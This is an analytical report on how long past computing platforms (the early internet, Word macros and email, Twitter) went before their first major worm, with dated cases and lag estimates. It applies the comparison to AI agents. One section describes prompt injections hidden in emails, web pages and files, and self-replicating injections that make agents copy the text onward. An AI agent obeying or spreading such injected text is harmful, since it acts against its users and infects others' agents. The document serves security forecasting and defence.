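# How long new computing platforms went before their first major worm, and what that suggests for AI agents

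## What is being measured

A computer worm is an attack that copies itself from one system to the next. Since the late 1980s, worms have spread across the early internet, through email, over social networks and among internet-connected devices. Each of these platforms was open for some time before its first damaging worm. AI agents, which are language models that use tools to take actions such as reading mail, editing files or running programs, have now come into use in much the same way. If past platforms typically went a certain number of years before their first damaging worm, how much can we infer from that number about AI agents?

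The time between a platform's start and its first major worm depends heavily on what counts as a worm and which date counts as the start. A broad definition or a later start date can reduce it from four years to a few weeks.

### Platforms, worms and major worms

A platform is a widely shared system, such as email or a social network, on which many people's programs, accounts or devices exchange data. The lag is the time from a platform's start to its first major worm. The warning time runs from the first public demonstration or warning that a worm was possible to the first damaging one. A platform can go ten years without a worm while its defenders have only the last year to act on a known danger. A worm that researchers release in a closed laboratory starts the warning time, but only a worm in the wild, meaning on real systems whose owners did not agree to it, can end the lag.

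Security researchers have often used "worm" more narrowly. Reynolds (1989), in *The Helminthiasis of the Internet*, described a worm as a program that runs independently and can pass a complete working version of itself to other machines. In 1996 the CERT Division, a computer security group at Carnegie Mellon University, added that a worm needs no human help once it has started, a definition that TechTarget's *computer worm* repeats. Applied strictly, that definition would exclude every email attack that waited for someone to open an attachment. Weaver, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *A Taxonomy of Computer Worms*, also distinguished worms from viruses, which need a user to act before they can spread. But they conceded that the line is blurred, and they classed Melissa and ILOVEYOU, two email attacks that relied on people opening them, as worms.

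The wider sense of "worm" suits this question better, so the comparison includes worms that need a user to click or open something as well as those that spread without any user action. A flooded mail server is the same problem for an organisation whether or not a user started the program. The distinction is also hard to apply to AI agents. An agent that opens its owner's mail performs the step that once required a person, and an attacker who wants it to act must mislead it, much as the writers of email worms misled recipients. Worms that depend on a click may therefore be the closer precedent, even though they don't meet the strict definition.

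Worms that depend on a click still need a separate label, because they spread at a different pace. Weaver and colleagues ranked worms by what activates them. Worms that must persuade a person to run them are the slowest. Those that wait for an unrelated act, such as logging in or restarting the machine, are somewhat faster, and those that start with a scheduled process, such as an automatic update, are faster again. The fastest attack services that are always switched on. Code Red I, which attacked web servers this way, compromised about 360,000 machines and took roughly 12 hours to reach its full extent. The time before a platform's first worm of that kind could be quite different from the time before its first infected attachment, and readers who prefer the strict definition should be able to exclude the click-dependent cases.

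A major worm is one that reached at least 100,000 machines or accounts, or that forced many organisations or a widely used service offline. The second test is for networks too small to have 100,000 machines, where a worm could still halt most of the work.

A fixed number has the drawback that large platforms reach it more easily. Twitter had more than 6 million account holders when a worm struck it in April 2009, according to the Associated Press' *Twitter tormented by nettlesome computer program* (2009), so 100,000 accounts would have been about one in sixty. On a platform with a billion accounts, it would be one in ten thousand. If lags seem to shorten over the decades, platform growth, rather than any change in attackers, may explain part of the shortening.

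A threshold set as a share of the platform would avoid this, but the share depends on a denominator that is rarely public and often disputed. Code Red I infected 360,000 machines, under 4% of the estimated 10 million running the web server software it attacked. Yet Weaver and colleagues cite evidence that these were nearly all of the machines that were both vulnerable and open to the public internet. The share is therefore tiny or almost total depending on which machines are included, while the count of infected machines is the same either way.

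### Launch date and adoption date

The lag before a platform's first major worm can start at the launch date, when the platform first became available, or at the adoption date, when it came into wide use. For Twitter, the choice makes a large difference to the length of the lag.

Twitter launched in 2006, with the first message sent on 21 March and the service opening to the public in July, according to Pew Research Center's *5 facts about Twitter at age 10*. Its adoption date is less clear, but either December 2008 or May 2009 would be defensible. *Twitter and Status Updating, Fall 2009* (Fox, Zickuhr and Smith, 2009) found that 11% of American internet users were on Twitter or a similar service in both December 2008 and April 2009, and 19% by September. It also cites figures from comScore, a firm that measures web traffic, which show Twitter's monthly visitors rising from about 2 million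 in December 2008 to more than 17 million in May 2009.

When the lag ends is also debatable. In 2009, a Twitter link labelled "Don't click" tricked people who followed it into reposting it from their own accounts. Internet News' *Twitter blocks Clickjacking attack with frame buster* (2009) dates the attack to 12 February. Twitter's *Clickjacking blocked* reported no harm beyond constant reposting. The link copied itself from account to account, so it was a worm in the broad sense, though a weak one.

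Over the Easter weekend that April, a more persistent worm came in four waves. Twitter reported in *Wily weekend worms* that it found about 90 compromised accounts in the first wave and about 100 in the second, and deleted almost 10,000 tweets. Walsh (2009), in *Twitter Worm Stopped, Malware Threat Persists*, reported tens of thousands of infected profiles. The counts differ by a factor of about 100, but both are below 100,000, so the worm was not major by either count.

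The first major worm on Twitter came in September 2010, when moving the mouse over a message was enough to repost it. An analyst at the security company Kaspersky Lab estimated that it hit up to half a million users, according to Threatpost's *Twitter Closes Web Hole After Attack Hits Up to 500,000*. This rough estimate was based on the length of the attack and a peak rate of up to 100 victims a second, a method that tends to overestimate the total. Twitter's own account, *All about onMouseOver incident*, doesn't include a count of victims, but eWeek's *Twitter Users Hit by Another Worm* also reports that hundreds of thousands of users were affected. Even if the Kaspersky estimate were five times too high, the worm would still meet the threshold.

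The table sets the three events against the three possible starts.

| Event on Twitter | Click needed? | Time since launch (July 2006) | Time since adoption, if December 2008 | Time since adoption, if May 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Don't click" link, February 2009 | Yes | 2 years 7 months | 2 months | 3 months before adoption |
| Easter weekend worm, April 2009 | Yes, according to Associated Press | 2 years 9 months | 4 months | 1 month before adoption |
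| Mouse-over worm, September 2010 (major) | No | 4 years 2 months | 1 year 9 months | 1 year 4 months |

The actual spread is even wider, because the 11% and 19% in the surveys include services similar to Twitter. Pew Research Center's *Planned Twitter IPO follows years of user growth* reports that 8% of online adults used Twitter itself in November 2010. If wide use starts at a tenth of online adults, the major worm came before Twitter was widely used.

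The first major worm is a better endpoint for the lag than the first worm of any size, because an attack on 100,000 accounts is much harder to miss than a small one. Whether a small outbreak gets recorded is a matter of luck. The Easter worm is easy to date because the company wrote about it within days, but an attack on a hundred accounts of some older network may have left no trace.

The comparison measures the lag from both the launch date and the adoption date wherever the record allows, because neither is good enough alone. A launch date can usually be fixed to the month, which leaves little room for adjusting the answer afterwards, but it counts years in which there was hardly anyone to infect. Those years matter because worms that search for targets by probing addresses spread at a rate proportional to the number of vulnerable machines, as Weaver and colleagues note. The adoption date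 is closer to the start of real exposure, but someone has to choose the survey and the cut-off, usually already knowing when the worm appeared. No single percentage would suit email, security cameras and software registries alike, so each adoption date is given with the usage figure behind it. AI agents are so new that moving the start date by a year changes their age by a large fraction.

The lag also depends on how finely platforms are divided. Twitter likened the Easter worm to Samy, an earlier worm on the social network MySpace. If all social networks count as one platform, the lag for that platform ended with Samy rather than with an attack on Twitter. Counting each service separately would produce more cases, but they would largely repeat one another because the services shared the same web technology and the same kinds of flaw. Broad groups are therefore the safer unit, although there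 are few of them.

### Base rates and the platforms without a major worm

A base rate is how often an event has happened in comparable past cases. An insurer who knows only a new driver's age starts from the accident record of other drivers of that age. The cases chosen for comparison are called the reference class, which here is earlier computing platforms.

The platforms resemble AI agents in different respects. Email users receive messages from strangers and might act on them, much as an agent reading an inbox might. Software registries distribute code that other people's machines run, and connected devices work for long periods with nobody watching. A forecaster who thinks one of these resemblances matters most will give the most weight to that platform's lag before its first major worm, but the historical record cannot show which weighting is right.

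The cases also influenced one another. By 2003 there were ready-made kits for building email worms, according to Weaver and colleagues, and the Slapper worm had reused code from an earlier worm. Defenders also learned from past outbreaks. The lags are therefore not independent, and the process that produced them changed over time, so their average deserves less confidence than the same average over unrelated events.

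Some platforms have had no major worm so far. Statisticians call such a case censored, meaning that its lag is known only to be longer than the platform's present age. Leaving these platforms out biases the result toward short lags. In an invented example, three platforms had major worms after 2, 4 and 6 years, and two others have had none after 10 and 18 years. The three known lags average 4 years, so a forecaster who looked only at those would expect a worm on the next platform at about that age. With all five in order (2, 4, 6, more than 10, more than 18), two of the five platforms have gone at least a decade without a major worm, and the middle value is 6 years no matter when, or whether, those two have one.

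Memory adds a bias in the same direction, because people remember a platform's security history by its disasters. A list of cases drawn from famous worms therefore leaves out every platform that never had one. The years those platforms went without a worm also belong in any estimate of the hazard rate, which is the chance per year of a first major worm on a platform that has not yet had one.

### What would count as a worm among AI agents

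The browser agent in OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) is a typical AI agent. It views web pages and clicks and types in the browser as its user would. A prompt injection is text placed where an agent will read it and obey it as if the user had written it. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* lists emails, websites and files as places to hide this text. A self-replicating prompt injection also makes the agent copy the text to places where other agents will read it.

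OpenAI disclosed on 25 September 2026 that its internal attack-testing system had found self-replicating prompt injections, according to *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026). Agents copied the injected text into their own emails and files, but only in simulation. The finding is therefore relevant to the warning time for AI agents but does not determine the lag before their first major worm.

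A model-driven worm is a program that uses a language model to choose how to break into each new machine and then copies itself there. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) presents a working example, tested inside a contained virtual network. The machines it attacks don't need to run any AI. In this comparison it would be a new kind of worm on an old platform, networked computers, whereas a self-replicating prompt injection can spread only where agents are running. Both could do serious harm, but only the prompt injection would end the lag for AI agents as a platform.

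### The rule for choosing cases

A platform is included in the comparison if it came into wide use, gave its users a way to send things to one another, and has a public record good enough to date both its start and its first major worm, or to show with fair confidence that there has been none. Platforms that have not yet had a major worm can therefore be included as censored cases.

Seven groups of platforms meet the criteria: the early internet, Word documents and email, instant messaging, social networks and web accounts, internet-connected devices, smartphones, and software package registries. Requiring a channel excludes machines that worked alone, however many people owned them, because a worm had no route between them. Requiring a good record is harder to defend. It skews the sample towards consumer services in the public eye and away from private corporate and military networks, whose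 operators had reasons to keep quiet about an outbreak. Nobody knows whether lags on those networks were longer or shorter. With only seven groups, redrawing the boundary of one or moving one adoption date by two years can noticeably shift the middle of the range, so the record supports only a rough span of years.

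## The early internet: the Morris worm of 1988

The early internet is the oldest platform in the comparison. It grew out of the Arpanet, a research network that the US Defense Department set up in 1969 to test whether computers could exchange data in small packets. In January 1983 the Arpanet switched to TCP/IP, a common set of rules that lets separately run networks exchange data. That month is the best launch date because the switch turned one experimental network into a system that others could join.

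Most of the growth came a few years later. According to the US General Accounting Office's review for Congress, *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a network database listed about 200 host computers in 1982, about 20,000 by early 1987 and more than 60,000 by early 1989. Many hosts were large machines that served dozens of people, and an estimate from October 1988 put the number of users at over half a million, nearly all of whom worked in research. No organisation ran the internet as a whole, and each university or laboratory looked after its own security, often through a researcher who did the job part-time.

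### The Xerox worms and the Christmas Tree program

Researchers had lost control of a self-copying program before the switch to TCP/IP. In the late 1970s John Shoch and Jon Hupp, at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, built programs that spread across the centre's network of about 100 computers and put idle machines to work at night. They called them worms, after the "tapeworm" program in John Brunner's 1975 novel *The Shockwave Rider*. An idle computer joined only by accepting a request to restart over the network, so the worms did not break into anything, and they had no means of writing to users' disks.

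In *The "Worm" Programs*, Shoch and Hupp (1982) describe leaving a small worm running one night. By morning, dozens of machines had crashed. Whenever someone restarted a machine, the worm took it over and crashed it again, and some of the computers were behind locked doors. Shoch and Hupp had prepared an emergency network message that would halt every copy. This stopped the worm but left 100 dead machines around the building. They suspected that one copy had become corrupted as it moved, though they never fully explained the failure. Afterwards they added a monitoring program that could shut down any worm that grew past a set size.

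That was a laboratory accident on machines whose users had agreed to take part. The Christmas Tree program of December 1987 spread in the wild, on the mainframes of companies and universities. It arrived by email as a holiday greeting. When a recipient ran it, it displayed its message and mailed itself to other people. *Merry christma* (Capek, Chess and colleagues, 2003) describes it as clogging networks worldwide. It hit IBM's internal network and the university network BITNET, and GAO cites reports of system shutdowns and of infected computers in over 130 countries.

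The Christmas Tree program needed a user to run it, but it still counts as a worm in this comparison. It was arguably a major one, since it took widely used services offline. However, the networks it spread through ran on different technology from the internet, so it doesn't count as the internet's first major worm. Few people treated it as a sign of things to come. The security company Sophos later recalled that it seemed at the time "a little bit of a flash in the pan".

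### How the Morris worm spread

Robert Tappan Morris was a first-year graduate student at Cornell University when he began writing a worm in October 1988. According to the Second Circuit's ruling on his appeal, *United States v. Morris* (1991), he wanted to show how poor network security was, using a program that would spread widely without drawing attention. On 2 November he released it from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to hide that it came from Cornell.

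The Morris worm could infect only two families of computer, both running closely related versions of Unix. It exploited flaws in two common network programs, guessed weak passwords, and abused a feature that let users move between machines without typing a password. Unix was so common that these few weaknesses exposed thousands of machines. A Berkeley researcher told GAO that about three-quarters of the computers on the internet ran some version of it. Researchers later named Morris II, a 2024 demonstration against AI assistants, after the Morris worm.

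It is less clear that anyone could have repaired the two flaws beforehand, since the Second Circuit credited Morris with discovering them. Separate break-ins later that November and in December are a better-documented case of a known flaw left open. The intruders used a hole in a file-transfer program that Berkeley had repaired in October, but other suppliers had not yet released the repair and some sites had not installed it everywhere. The other two weaknesses the worm used were already familiar. Spafford, who helped fight the worm at Purdue University, wrote in *The Internet Worm Incident* (1991) that the password-free feature had often let intruders in before.

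Morris had tried to stop the worm from piling up on machines it had already infected. Each new copy checked whether another was present and normally quit if it found one. But he worried that defenders would fake the sign of an existing copy, so he had the worm ignore the result one time in seven. He badly underestimated how often copies would reach the same machine. *The Morris Worm* (Orman, 2003) explains that the safeguard also weakened as the infection grew, because the check could fail on overloaded machines. Some computers ran a hundred or more copies and could do nothing else.

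Spafford, who had read the reconstructed program, was more sceptical than the court that it was a harmless experiment. The program contained nothing meant to destroy data, but it also had no way to stop spreading, and Morris had taken trouble to hide it. Whatever he intended, all the damage came from the program copying itself. GAO found no destroyed or altered files, only lost computing time and the staff time needed to get machines running again.

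### How sites stopped it

The first reports came in at about 9 p.m. Eastern time on 2 November. By early the next morning the worm had reached most of the country's major research centres, including Berkeley, MIT, a NASA centre and the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Many sites disconnected from the network. At 11:30 a.m. on 3 November the Defense Communications Agency cut the mail links between the Arpanet and Milnet, the military's unclassified network, for almost a day.

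Disconnecting from the network protected individual sites but slowed the spread of repairs, which were sent over the same network. A group at Berkeley sent out a first partial repair before 6 a.m. on 3 November and posted repairs for both flaws that evening. Spafford forwarded the first repair at 8:18 a.m., but his message didn't reach the University of Maryland until 9 p.m. At 3:34 a.m., a friend of Morris's at Harvard had posted an anonymous warning with brief advice on stopping the worm, but it took more than a day to get through. Berkeley and MIT, which did much of the analysis, never cut their outside connections.

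Most sites had removed the worm by the evening of Friday 4 November, two days after its release. University programmers who already knew one another did almost all of the work. Most machines were back online by 8 November, although some sites stayed disconnected for several weeks. Stray copies of the worm were still trying to spread in early December.

### Where the figure of 6,000 machines comes from

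The usual estimate is that the worm infected 6,000 machines, or a tenth of the internet. The figure dates from the evening of 3 November, when a television crew visited MIT and two officials there said that the internet had 60,000 hosts and that the worm had infected perhaps 10% of MIT's 2,000. Eichin and Rochlis, who were part of the MIT team, call the 10% "a pure guess" in *With Microscope and Tweezers* (1989). Reporters applied it to all 60,000 hosts, and some then reported the result as "at least" 6,000.

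Even an accurate count at MIT would have been a poor basis for estimating infections across the whole network, because infection rates varied widely between sites. SRI International, a research institute in California, shut down over 120 machines and found between a third and a half of them infected. At the University of Pennsylvania, the worm made repeated attempts to break in but infected no machines.

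GAO found that nobody had officially counted the infected machines, but it cited a Harvard researcher's estimate of 1,000 to 3,000, based on questioning users over the internet. In *The Internet Worm Incident*, first published in 1989, Spafford wrote that the worm had affected less than 5% of machines, which would be under 3,000. In 2003, in *A Failure to Learn from the Past*, he cited estimates of 3,000 to 6,000. The evidence supports little more precision than a range of 1,000 to 6,000.

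The cost is even less certain. The same Harvard researcher estimated total losses at between $100,000 and $10 million. The lowest figure is almost certainly too low, because NASA's Ames Research Center and Lawrence Livermore alone reported losses of $72,500 and $100,000. *Viruses*, a trade magazine article (Zalud, 1989), gave a total of $96 million for 6,200 infected machines, or about $15,500 a machine. That total is hard to believe, because Livermore's estimate for its entire site was only about six times the per-machine figure.

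However these disputes are resolved, the worm was major under the second test, because it forced many organisations offline, some of them for weeks. It could not have reached 100,000 machines, because the network had only 60,000.

### CERT and the first felony conviction

On 8 November about 50 researchers and officials met to review the attack. They concluded that informal contacts among Unix programmers had stopped the worm and that future emergencies would need a permanent centre. The Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, then founded the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University. It started with five staff and more than 100 outside specialists on call, and it could recommend action but not order it.

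Accounts conflict on what prompted the creation of CERT. GAO dates it to mid-November, which would make it a direct response to the worm. Spafford attributes it to a break-in on Milnet on 29 November that came so soon after the worm. Either way, the internet had no central place to report an attack until after its first major one.

The legal response took longer. In June 1989 GAO noted that no federal court had yet tried a case of this kind, and that it was unclear whether the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 covered a program that only slowed machines down. A jury nevertheless convicted Morris of a felony, the first such conviction under the act. In May 1990 the trial court sentenced him to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. He appealed, arguing that prosecutors should have been required to prove he meant to cause harm. The Second Circuit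 disagreed in March 1991, holding that they only had to prove he had intentionally entered computers without authorisation. Under that reading, a researcher whose experiment escapes onto other people's machines could not argue in defence that they meant no damage.

### The lag and the warning time

The Morris worm came 5 years and 10 months after the internet's launch in January 1983. Early 1987 is a reasonable adoption date, since the number of hosts had by then grown a hundredfold in about five years, and the lag from then was a little under two years. "Wide use" still meant use by researchers. Counting from the start of the Arpanet in 1969 would give a lag of 19 years, but for most of that time the network had a few hundred machines at most. If the mainframe mail networks counted as part of the same platform, the lag would end with the Christmas Tree program, 4 years and 11 months after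 January 1983.

The warning time was longer than the lag from launch, because the first warning came before the platform existed in its TCP/IP form. *Notes on the "Worm" programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1980), an early account of their work, circulated among internet researchers in May 1980, eight and a half years before the Morris worm. The warning time was 6 years and 8 months if counted from their fuller paper of March 1982, which describes the runaway worm. An experimental program called Creeper had moved between Arpanet machines as early as 1971, and a later version copied itself, so a generous reading could extend the warning time to about 17 years.

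These warnings were incomplete. The Xerox worms showed that a self-copying program could get out of control, but they ran on machines that accepted them. Nobody had shown how quickly a program could force its way across the internet. According to Orman, many people assumed that computers connected only by email were safe from worms, even though the Christmas Tree program had disproved that on other networks less than a year earlier.

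Much of the lag was also due to chance. Morris began work in October and released the worm on 2 November, so the attack took one student about a month. Technical difficulty therefore cannot explain most of the nearly six-year wait. The internet was still a small research community, and until then no one in it had been both able and willing to try.

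## Word macros and email: Concept, Melissa and ILOVEYOU

By the mid-1990s, office workers in much of the world were exchanging Microsoft Word documents, which could carry macros. A macro is a series of commands that automates a task inside an application, such as formatting a page or totalling a column. Users could record one by pressing keys or write one in a macro language. Muttik (1999), in *Throwback Thursday*, notes that modern macro languages had become as complex as general programming languages. Macros could also change files, so someone could write one that copied itself from one document to another. Antivirus researchers call such a macro a macro virus.

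Word documents count as a platform because so many people opened them in the same software. The trade magazine Virus Bulletin called Word "the common denominator of word processing systems". In 1997 Microsoft's Office suite, which includes Word, earned an estimated 89% of the revenue in its market, according to GAO's *Information Security* (1999). Word ran on both Windows and the Macintosh, and many macro viruses worked on either. Few people thought of a document as a risk. O'Reilly's *Macro Viruses* explains that until 1995 antivirus researchers could limit their searches to programs and the start-up sectors of disks.

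The older spreadsheet Lotus 1-2-3 also had macros, and researchers had shown long before that a macro could copy itself between files, yet no outbreak followed. Muttik's explanation is that Lotus macros could reach files only through the program's menus, so users would have seen the infection happen on screen. Fred Cohen and Ralf Burger had discussed macro viruses in the 1980s, and Harold Highland had written a paper on them in 1989. According to O'Reilly, the antivirus industry was perplexed that macro viruses never became widespread in Lotus 1-2-3 or the word processor WordPerfect.

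### From a demonstration to the commonest virus

Late in 1994 the researcher Joel McNamara wrote what was probably the first Word macro virus, to show that it could be done. It notified the user of what it was doing and caused no harm. The security company F-Secure reports that McNamara published a detailed study of macro viruses at the same time but withheld the virus until someone else's appeared in 1995. F-Secure objected even to that delayed release because it expected others to borrow the technique, although virus writers could already copy it from the virus then in circulation.

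That example was Concept. Roll's *Big Macro Attack* (1997) dates the discovery of macro viruses to July 1995, while The Independent's *Following the wrong script* dates it to August. The Independent article also repeats an industry rumour, never confirmed by Microsoft, that a Microsoft contractor wrote Concept and that it escaped on a CD-ROM the company sent out. Concept made it hard for users to save their documents but was "not very destructive", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *New Kind of Virus Riles Fanfare for Windows 95*.

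Concept could not send itself anywhere. It copied itself into a user's documents, which people then shared by disk, office network or email. Even so, in January and February 1996 it hit more than a third of the sites in a survey by the National Computer Security Association (NCSA), an American industry body. The Christian Science Monitor's *Costly Computer Gremlins Sneak Back* reported that Concept accounted for just under half of all virus encounters at those sites. In the NCSA's 1997 survey it had infected 49% of companies, according to Computerworld New Zealand's *Word Concept most virulent virus ever says NCSA*. The 1996 table in Virus Bulletin's *Virus Prevalence* gives Concept a much smaller share, 15.8%, but it counts reports over a whole year, so the figures are hard to compare. Concept's share in that table was still more than twice that of the next virus.

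Other virus writers followed. Martin (2016) reports in *Throwback Thursday* that when macro viruses first appeared, viruses for DOS, Microsoft's older operating system, outnumbered all others by more than 100 to one. By 1997 macro viruses made up 80% of attacks in the NCSA survey, according to Roll. CERT (1999) cites a count of over 1,000 variants by 1998, and Muttik put the total at about 5,000 in 1999. Most of the cost came from cleaning up. Organisations in the early 1996 survey that had suffered a virus incident of any kind spent an average of $8,100 and ten person-days on it.

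Concept probably reached 100,000 machines, enough to count as a major worm. The NCSA estimated that in early 1996 there were about 10 virus encounters per 1,000 computers a month, nearly half of them with Concept. At that rate, 10 million computers would have had almost 100,000 encounters with it in two months, and far more than 10 million were in use. But not every encounter is an infection, and nobody counted infected machines. A better reason to leave Concept out is that it copied itself only between files, and people carried every copy from one system to the next. Melissa sent itself, so it is the better endpoint for the lag. If the number of machines were the only criterion, the lag would end with Concept.

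### Melissa, March 1999

On 26 March 1999 David L. Smith, of New Jersey, used a stolen America Online account to post a Word document infected with the Melissa virus to an internet discussion group. If someone opened the document and allowed its macros to run, the virus infected their copy of Word. On computers with Outlook, Microsoft's mail program, it also mailed an infected document to the first 50 entries in the address book, so recipients saw a message from a colleague or friend. CERT (1999) concluded that the virus needed a person to open a document, and it knew of no new flaw that the virus exploited.

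The first confirmed reports reached CERT that Friday. By Monday 29 March, Melissa had infected more than 100,000 computers at over 300 organisations, according to CERT figures that GAO gave to Congress. One site received 32,000 copies in 45 minutes. These totals are probably too low, because GAO also testified that Melissa disrupted thousands of companies. BBC News' *Love Bug's creator tracked down to repair shop in Manila* gives a common later estimate of a million machines, but Melissa was a major worm on any of these figures.

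Melissa's damage came from the volume of mail it sent. Many addresses in an office worker's address book belong to colleagues, so the copies quickly overloaded the organisation's own mail servers, and some sites took their mail offline. The Los Angeles Times (1999) reported that Microsoft was among the companies affected and limited its email. GAO knew of no permanent damage to systems and no loss of sensitive government data, although Melissa could send out a confidential document without its owner knowing.

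Microsoft's programmers worked with CERT and antivirus companies on a remedy, and Microsoft (1999) advised users to delete the message unopened. New variants soon appeared that got past the updated detection software. According to press reports that GAO cites, organisations that had trained their staff and warned them of the attack fared much better than others.

A tip from America Online led investigators to Smith, and they arrested him on 1 April, six days after the release. He pleaded guilty that December and accepted that Melissa had caused more than $80 million in damage. In May 2002 a federal judge sentenced him to 20 months in prison and a $5,000 fine, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Creator of Melissa Computer Virus Sentenced to 20 Months in Federal Prison* (2002). The sentencing guideline range was 46 to 57 months, but Smith had cooperated extensively in other investigations.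 Morris had received probation nine years before Smith's plea.

### ILOVEYOU, May 2000

In April 1999 Keith Rhodes of GAO told Congress that the next virus would probably spread faster and do more damage. ILOVEYOU did both on 4 May 2000, 13 months after Melissa. It arrived as an email from someone the recipient knew, with what looked like a love letter attached. The attachment was a script, a short program that Windows could run directly, so this attack did not depend on Word. When a recipient opened it, the script mailed itself to everyone in their Outlook address books and overwrote picture, video and music files. It also tried to spread through internet chat and to install a program that stole passwords.

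By 6 p.m. on ILOVEYOU's first day, CERT had received reports involving more than 420,000 internet hosts, according to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2000). GAO says ILOVEYOU spread faster than Melissa because it mailed itself to the whole address book instead of 50 entries, and because it struck during the working week, whereas Melissa's spread had run into a weekend.

Many organisations, including AT&T, Ford and the Washington Post, had to take networks offline for hours. The British Parliament shut down its email for several hours, according to BBC News. WHYY's *'ILOVEYOU'* recounts that technicians in the US Army's largest command traced the trouble to an email server with 50,000 users. GAO's *Information Security* (2000) lists reports of infections in at least 14 federal agencies and in some classified military systems. Some military commands cut off all email for an extended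 period, while others hardly changed their routine.

The burden on individual agencies varied just as widely. The Department of Health and Human Services received about 3 million of the messages, and email was disrupted in parts of the department for up to six days. The Veterans Health Administration had received 7 million by 10 May, compared with 750,000 during the Melissa outbreak. The Department of Labor needed more than 2,800 hours of staff and contractor time to recover, while the Justice Department estimated that its cleanup took under 100 hours. At NASA, the worm damaged at least 1,000 files, some of which had no usable backup.

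Outside these organisations, many people hardly noticed. In a survey for Pew Research Center's *The Love Bug*, 15% of American email users said they had received the message and 4%, equivalent to about 3 million people, said they had opened it. The usual share of Americans used email that day. Pew interviewed only 357 email users, so the 4% represents about 14 people and the true number could be much higher or lower. Even so, the survey result is hard to reconcile with the 45 million infected machines that BBC News reports, unless the great majority were outside the United States. Damage estimates are also imprecise, ranging from $100 million to over $10 billion.

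Official warnings came too late for most victims. An alert centre run by financial firms discovered the worm at 3 a.m. Eastern time and told its members immediately, according to Government Executive's *Watchdog criticizes federal response to e-mail virus* (2000). The FBI's National Infrastructure Protection Center heard at 5:45 a.m. but spent about two hours trying to confirm the report. It posted a brief notice at 11 a.m. and gave no advice on handling the worm until 10 p.m. Twelve of the 20 agencies GAO spoke to first learned of ILOVEYOU from their own users. The FBI centre had some reason for caution, because antivirus companies were identifying 20 to 30 new viruses a day, and most turned out to be fairly harmless or were stopped by existing software.

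Investigators traced the worm to an apartment in Manila and to Onel de Guzman, a computer science student. The Philippines had no law against computer crime at the time. Its president signed one on 14 June 2000, amid criticism over the ILOVEYOU case (Knowles, 2000, *Philippine president signs e-commerce law*), but it did not apply to earlier acts. Investigators instead charged de Guzman on 29 June under a law that normally covers credit card fraud, and prosecutors dropped the case in August (Nextgov, 2000, *Love bug charges dropped*). Twenty years later de Guzman, who was by then repairing phones in a Manila shopping mall, admitted that he had written the worm.

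### Joining documents to the address book

Macro viruses had circulated for three years and eight months before Melissa, and had become the most common viruses in the world. They wasted a lot of staff time, but Melissa was the first of them to shut down mail systems on a large scale. GAO attributed the difference to Melissa's ability to use Microsoft's mail program and the speed at which it spread. Concept took about half a year to reach a third of the sites in the NCSA survey, whereas Melissa reached 100,000 computers in three days.

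De Guzman's account of ILOVEYOU has the same turning point. He told BBC News that he began with a virus that stole internet passwords, which he sent to people in the Philippines he had met in chat rooms. In spring 2000 he made it mail itself to each victim's contacts, and within 24 hours of its release it was causing serious problems around the world. De Guzman has an obvious interest in presenting himself as a small-time thief, but CBS News' *Love Bug Suspect Off The Hook* reported in 2000 that his college had rejected his thesis proposal for a password-stealing program, which supports his claim that the theft came first.

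The growth of email could explain part of the change. A macro virus that mailed itself in 1995 would have found fewer people with email and fewer address books to use, so it might have died out. The Christmas Tree program had already used contact lists to spread on mainframes in 1987, but Office made the same method possible on a very large number of office computers. By the late 1990s, Microsoft's software both opened the documents and held the addresses on those computers, and a program in one application could operate the other.

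For AI agents, it may be better to measure the lag before the first major worm from the date when many users began to let agents both read incoming mail and send it, rather than from the launch of the first agent.

### How long the lag was

The earliest sensible start date for Word's macros is late 1989, when the first Windows version of Word came out, and the latest possible is late 1994, when McNamara wrote a working virus in the macro language. Word was certainly in wide use by early 1996, since Concept could not have reached a third of the surveyed sites unless their staff were already exchanging Word documents.

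Email predates the TCP/IP internet, so January 1983 is a conservative launch date. Its adoption date is harder to determine. Pew counted 84 million American email users in 2000, or 45% of Americans, but that was after Melissa. The best earlier evidence is a survey reported in ZDNet's *Study*, which found that email carried 32% of virus infections in 1998 and more than half in 1999, when it overtook floppy disks. This suggests a rough adoption date of 1998 for email as a way to share files. The measure is imperfect because it counts only infected files, and the spread of macro viruses would itself have raised email's share.

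| Platform | Starting point | Lag to Melissa (March 1999) |
|---|---|---|
| Word macros | First Windows version of Word, late 1989 | About 9 years |
| Word macros | Latest possible date for the macro language, late 1994 | About 4 years |
| Word macros | Wide exchange of Word documents, early 1996 | About 3 years |
| Email | Launch of the internet, January 1983 | 16 years 2 months |
| Email | Common route for files, 1998 | About 1 year |
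| Word and Outlook together | 1997 versions, the oldest that Melissa could use | About 2 years |

If the lag for Word macros were measured to Concept, it would fall to between five and six years from 1989, and to less than a year from late 1994. The lag for email from its launch is long only if the Christmas Tree program is left out. The two-year lag for the combined platform is the most informative figure, because the parts Melissa needed were not all in place until 1997. It is also the most prone to hindsight bias, since nobody in 1997 treated Word and Outlook as a single platform.

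The warning time before Melissa was about 4 years and 3 months, counting from McNamara's demonstration in December 1994, or about ten years, counting from Highland's paper. Like the Xerox worms, McNamara's virus was an incomplete warning, since it copied itself between documents but did not send them to anyone. The Christmas Tree program had sent itself to other users seven years earlier, and defenders who put the two together would have foreseen Melissa.

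### Repairs that took until 2022

Microsoft offered its first defence against macro viruses within months of Concept. By February 1996 it had a tool that checked for them whenever Word started, according to *Winword Macro Viruses* (Klur, 1996), a post to a security mailing list. Users could disable the tool, and Klur was unsure whether it worked when another program, such as a web browser, opened the document. By the time of Melissa, Word could also warn users that a document contained macros and let them block the macros. The US Department of Energy expected this warning to limit the damage, because most of its staff did not use macros and would notice something odd. Melissa still spread widely in the department.

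Users can dismiss a warning, and Dustin Childs, of the security company Trend Micro, said in TechTarget's *Microsoft disables VBA macros by default* that they have a long record of clicking through such messages. Melissa also lowered Word's security settings when it ran, so a single careless click weakened the protection for later documents. ILOVEYOU did not trigger the macro warning because it was a separate script. Training helped in both outbreaks. Parts of the Commerce, Treasury and Justice departments received many ILOVEYOU messages, but few people opened them, because staff were suspicious of unexpected mail.

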